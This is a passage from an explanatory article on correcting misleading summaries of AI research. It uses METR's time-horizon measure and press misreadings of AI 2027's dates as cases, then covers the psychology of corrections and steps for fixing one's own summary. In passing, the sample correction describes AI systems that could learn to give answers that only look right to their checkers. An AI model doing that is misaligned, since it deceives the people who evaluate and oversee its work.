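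In a post on METR's website on 22 January 2026 (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors wrote that people often overstated the measure's precision and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support.

| How people may read the figure | The author's correction |
|---|---|
| Claude can work alone for almost five hours | It can replace that much human labour with a 50% success rate, and usually finishes much faster than a person |
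| The figure is precise | The true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5 |
| It applies to any kind of work | Horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter |
| People can hand over any task below the horizon | Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more |

The last correction makes a large practical difference. According to a formula in a March post by METR (2026), a system with a 50% horizon of *h* succeeds with probability *p* on tasks of length *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β), where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a value chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple, a system with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would have an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 72 minutes and a 98% chance on tasks of about six minutes. Summaries shouldn't quote the six-minute figure as a finding, because METR has too few tasks to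 measure such high reliability well.

The January post also lists the conclusions its author still stood by, which keeps readers from dismissing the whole measure as worthless. The main one was that horizons had doubled every six to seven months over the long run. But horizons have grown faster since 2024, so a writer shouldn't give that figure as the current pace.

The January post doesn't name any article that got the measure wrong, so readers can't check whether a particular outlet fixed its wording. A week later, METR (2026) kept the comparison with people by describing a "human-equivalent" time horizon, and released new estimates based on more tasks. In March, METR disclosed a mistake in its statistical model and gave the date of the fix. Anyone who quotes the figure of 4 hours 49 minutes should therefore say that it predates the January 2026 estimates, and look for a more recent figure.

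### AI 2027 and the year in its title

The correction to *AI 2027* names the articles it disputes. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) introduces its scenario as a "best guess" and "one of many possible futures". Alexander subtitled his launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But the scenario's title gives a year without a caveat.

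Around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprinted Guardian story, said that he and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. It also said that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines, but the headline left out both points.

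The team replied in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which sorts the press errors into three kinds:

- Some articles implied that the team had been confident about 2027.
- Some compared the old most likely year with a different statistic from the team's new model.
- Some treated the dates displayed on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, when they came from his co-author Eli Lifland's assumptions.

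Kokotajlo's median date for AGI, roughly AI that can replace people at most cognitive tasks, had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. These delays are real but much shorter than the seven years a reader might infer from "2027" and "2034", though that comparison also involves a different milestone.

The statistic in the second error is the date the model gives when every input is set to its median value, which is easy to mistake for the median date. Suppose a project has two independent steps, and each is equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each step is two years, so with median inputs the model gives four years. But only four of the nine equally likely combinations take four years or less, and the true median is ten years.

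The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame. It called the second error "tricky" because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's dates by default. It also published a history of both men's forecasts, which makes the journalists' mistake easier to understand. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025, which covered most of the time the team was writing the scenario. He moved it to 2028 only about two months before publication.

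Inc. magazine went much further than the Guardian. A blog's repost of its article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), begins by saying that Kokotajlo predicted the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, humanity dies in only one of the two endings, and not until mid-2030.

Translations kept whatever was in their source. Ekko Noticias' *Un experto en IA predijo que la IA acabaría con la humanidad*, whose Spanish text closely matches Inc.'s, repeats the date of April 2027 for the end of the world. tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian report based on the Guardian's story, keeps the caveat that 2027 was the most likely date and not the only possible one. Two articles are weak evidence, but they fit the findings about press releases.

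The team had added a note to the scenario's introduction on 22 November 2025, explaining that 2027 was its most likely year and that its median estimates were somewhat later. The repost of Inc.'s article is from the following January, so the note didn't prevent the worst version. It did reach at least one later report, from Austria. Industriemagazin's *AI 2027* tells readers that the scenario isn't a certain prediction and that 2027 was the most likely single year, while the team's medians were later.

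That correction covers only the date. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026), Lifland said the team had tried to choose the most likely course for the main developments but had to fill in many details it considered unlikely. He recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI systems have in the story. Writing in a summary that the team "predicts" those goals is the same kind of mistake as writing that it predicted 2027.

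### How far a correction can undo a false belief

People often keep using a false claim even when they remember its correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a 1994 study by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants who remembered the correction still used the paint or gas to explain features of the fire. They relied on it less when the correction also gave another cause, such as arson.

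Later experiments have generally found that corrections reduce a false claim's influence but don't eliminate it. So a correction should give readers something to believe instead. "Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and 2027 was the single most likely year" is a better correction than "Kokotajlo did not predict 2027", which offers no new date, so readers can fall back on the old one.

Most of these experiments concern false facts in short stories, and the results may not apply to a condition that a summary left out. An omitted condition might be easier to correct, since the reader only has to add an "unless" to a familiar claim, or harder, because "AI will deceive us" is simpler to remember without the condition. Either way, a correction can't help people who saw only the original summary.

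### Correcting your own summary

A summarizer who finds an error in their own published text can do the following:

1. Reread the source, in the version you summarized, and write down what your readers now wrongly believe. Check the rest of the summary while the source is open.
2. Correct every place where the error appears, including the headline, the preview text and your own social media posts. Many people will have seen nothing else.
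3. Add a dated note near the top. Give the correct claim first, then what you wrote before, and say which conclusions still stand. A spelling mistake doesn't need a note.
4. If the source has changed since you wrote, label that as an update and keep the old figure visible, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did when 65% became 75%.
5. Tell the source's author and anyone who republished, translated or cited your version. They may not look at your page again.
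6. Search for your old wording a few weeks later, and write to anyone who is still repeating it.

For a newsletter that overstated the invented researcher's claim, the note might read:

> **Correction, 9 March:** The paper argues that some AI systems could learn to give answers that only look right, unless developers find a better way to check them. We originally wrote that AI systems will do this. We have changed the headline and the second paragraph. Our description of how companies train these systems was correct.
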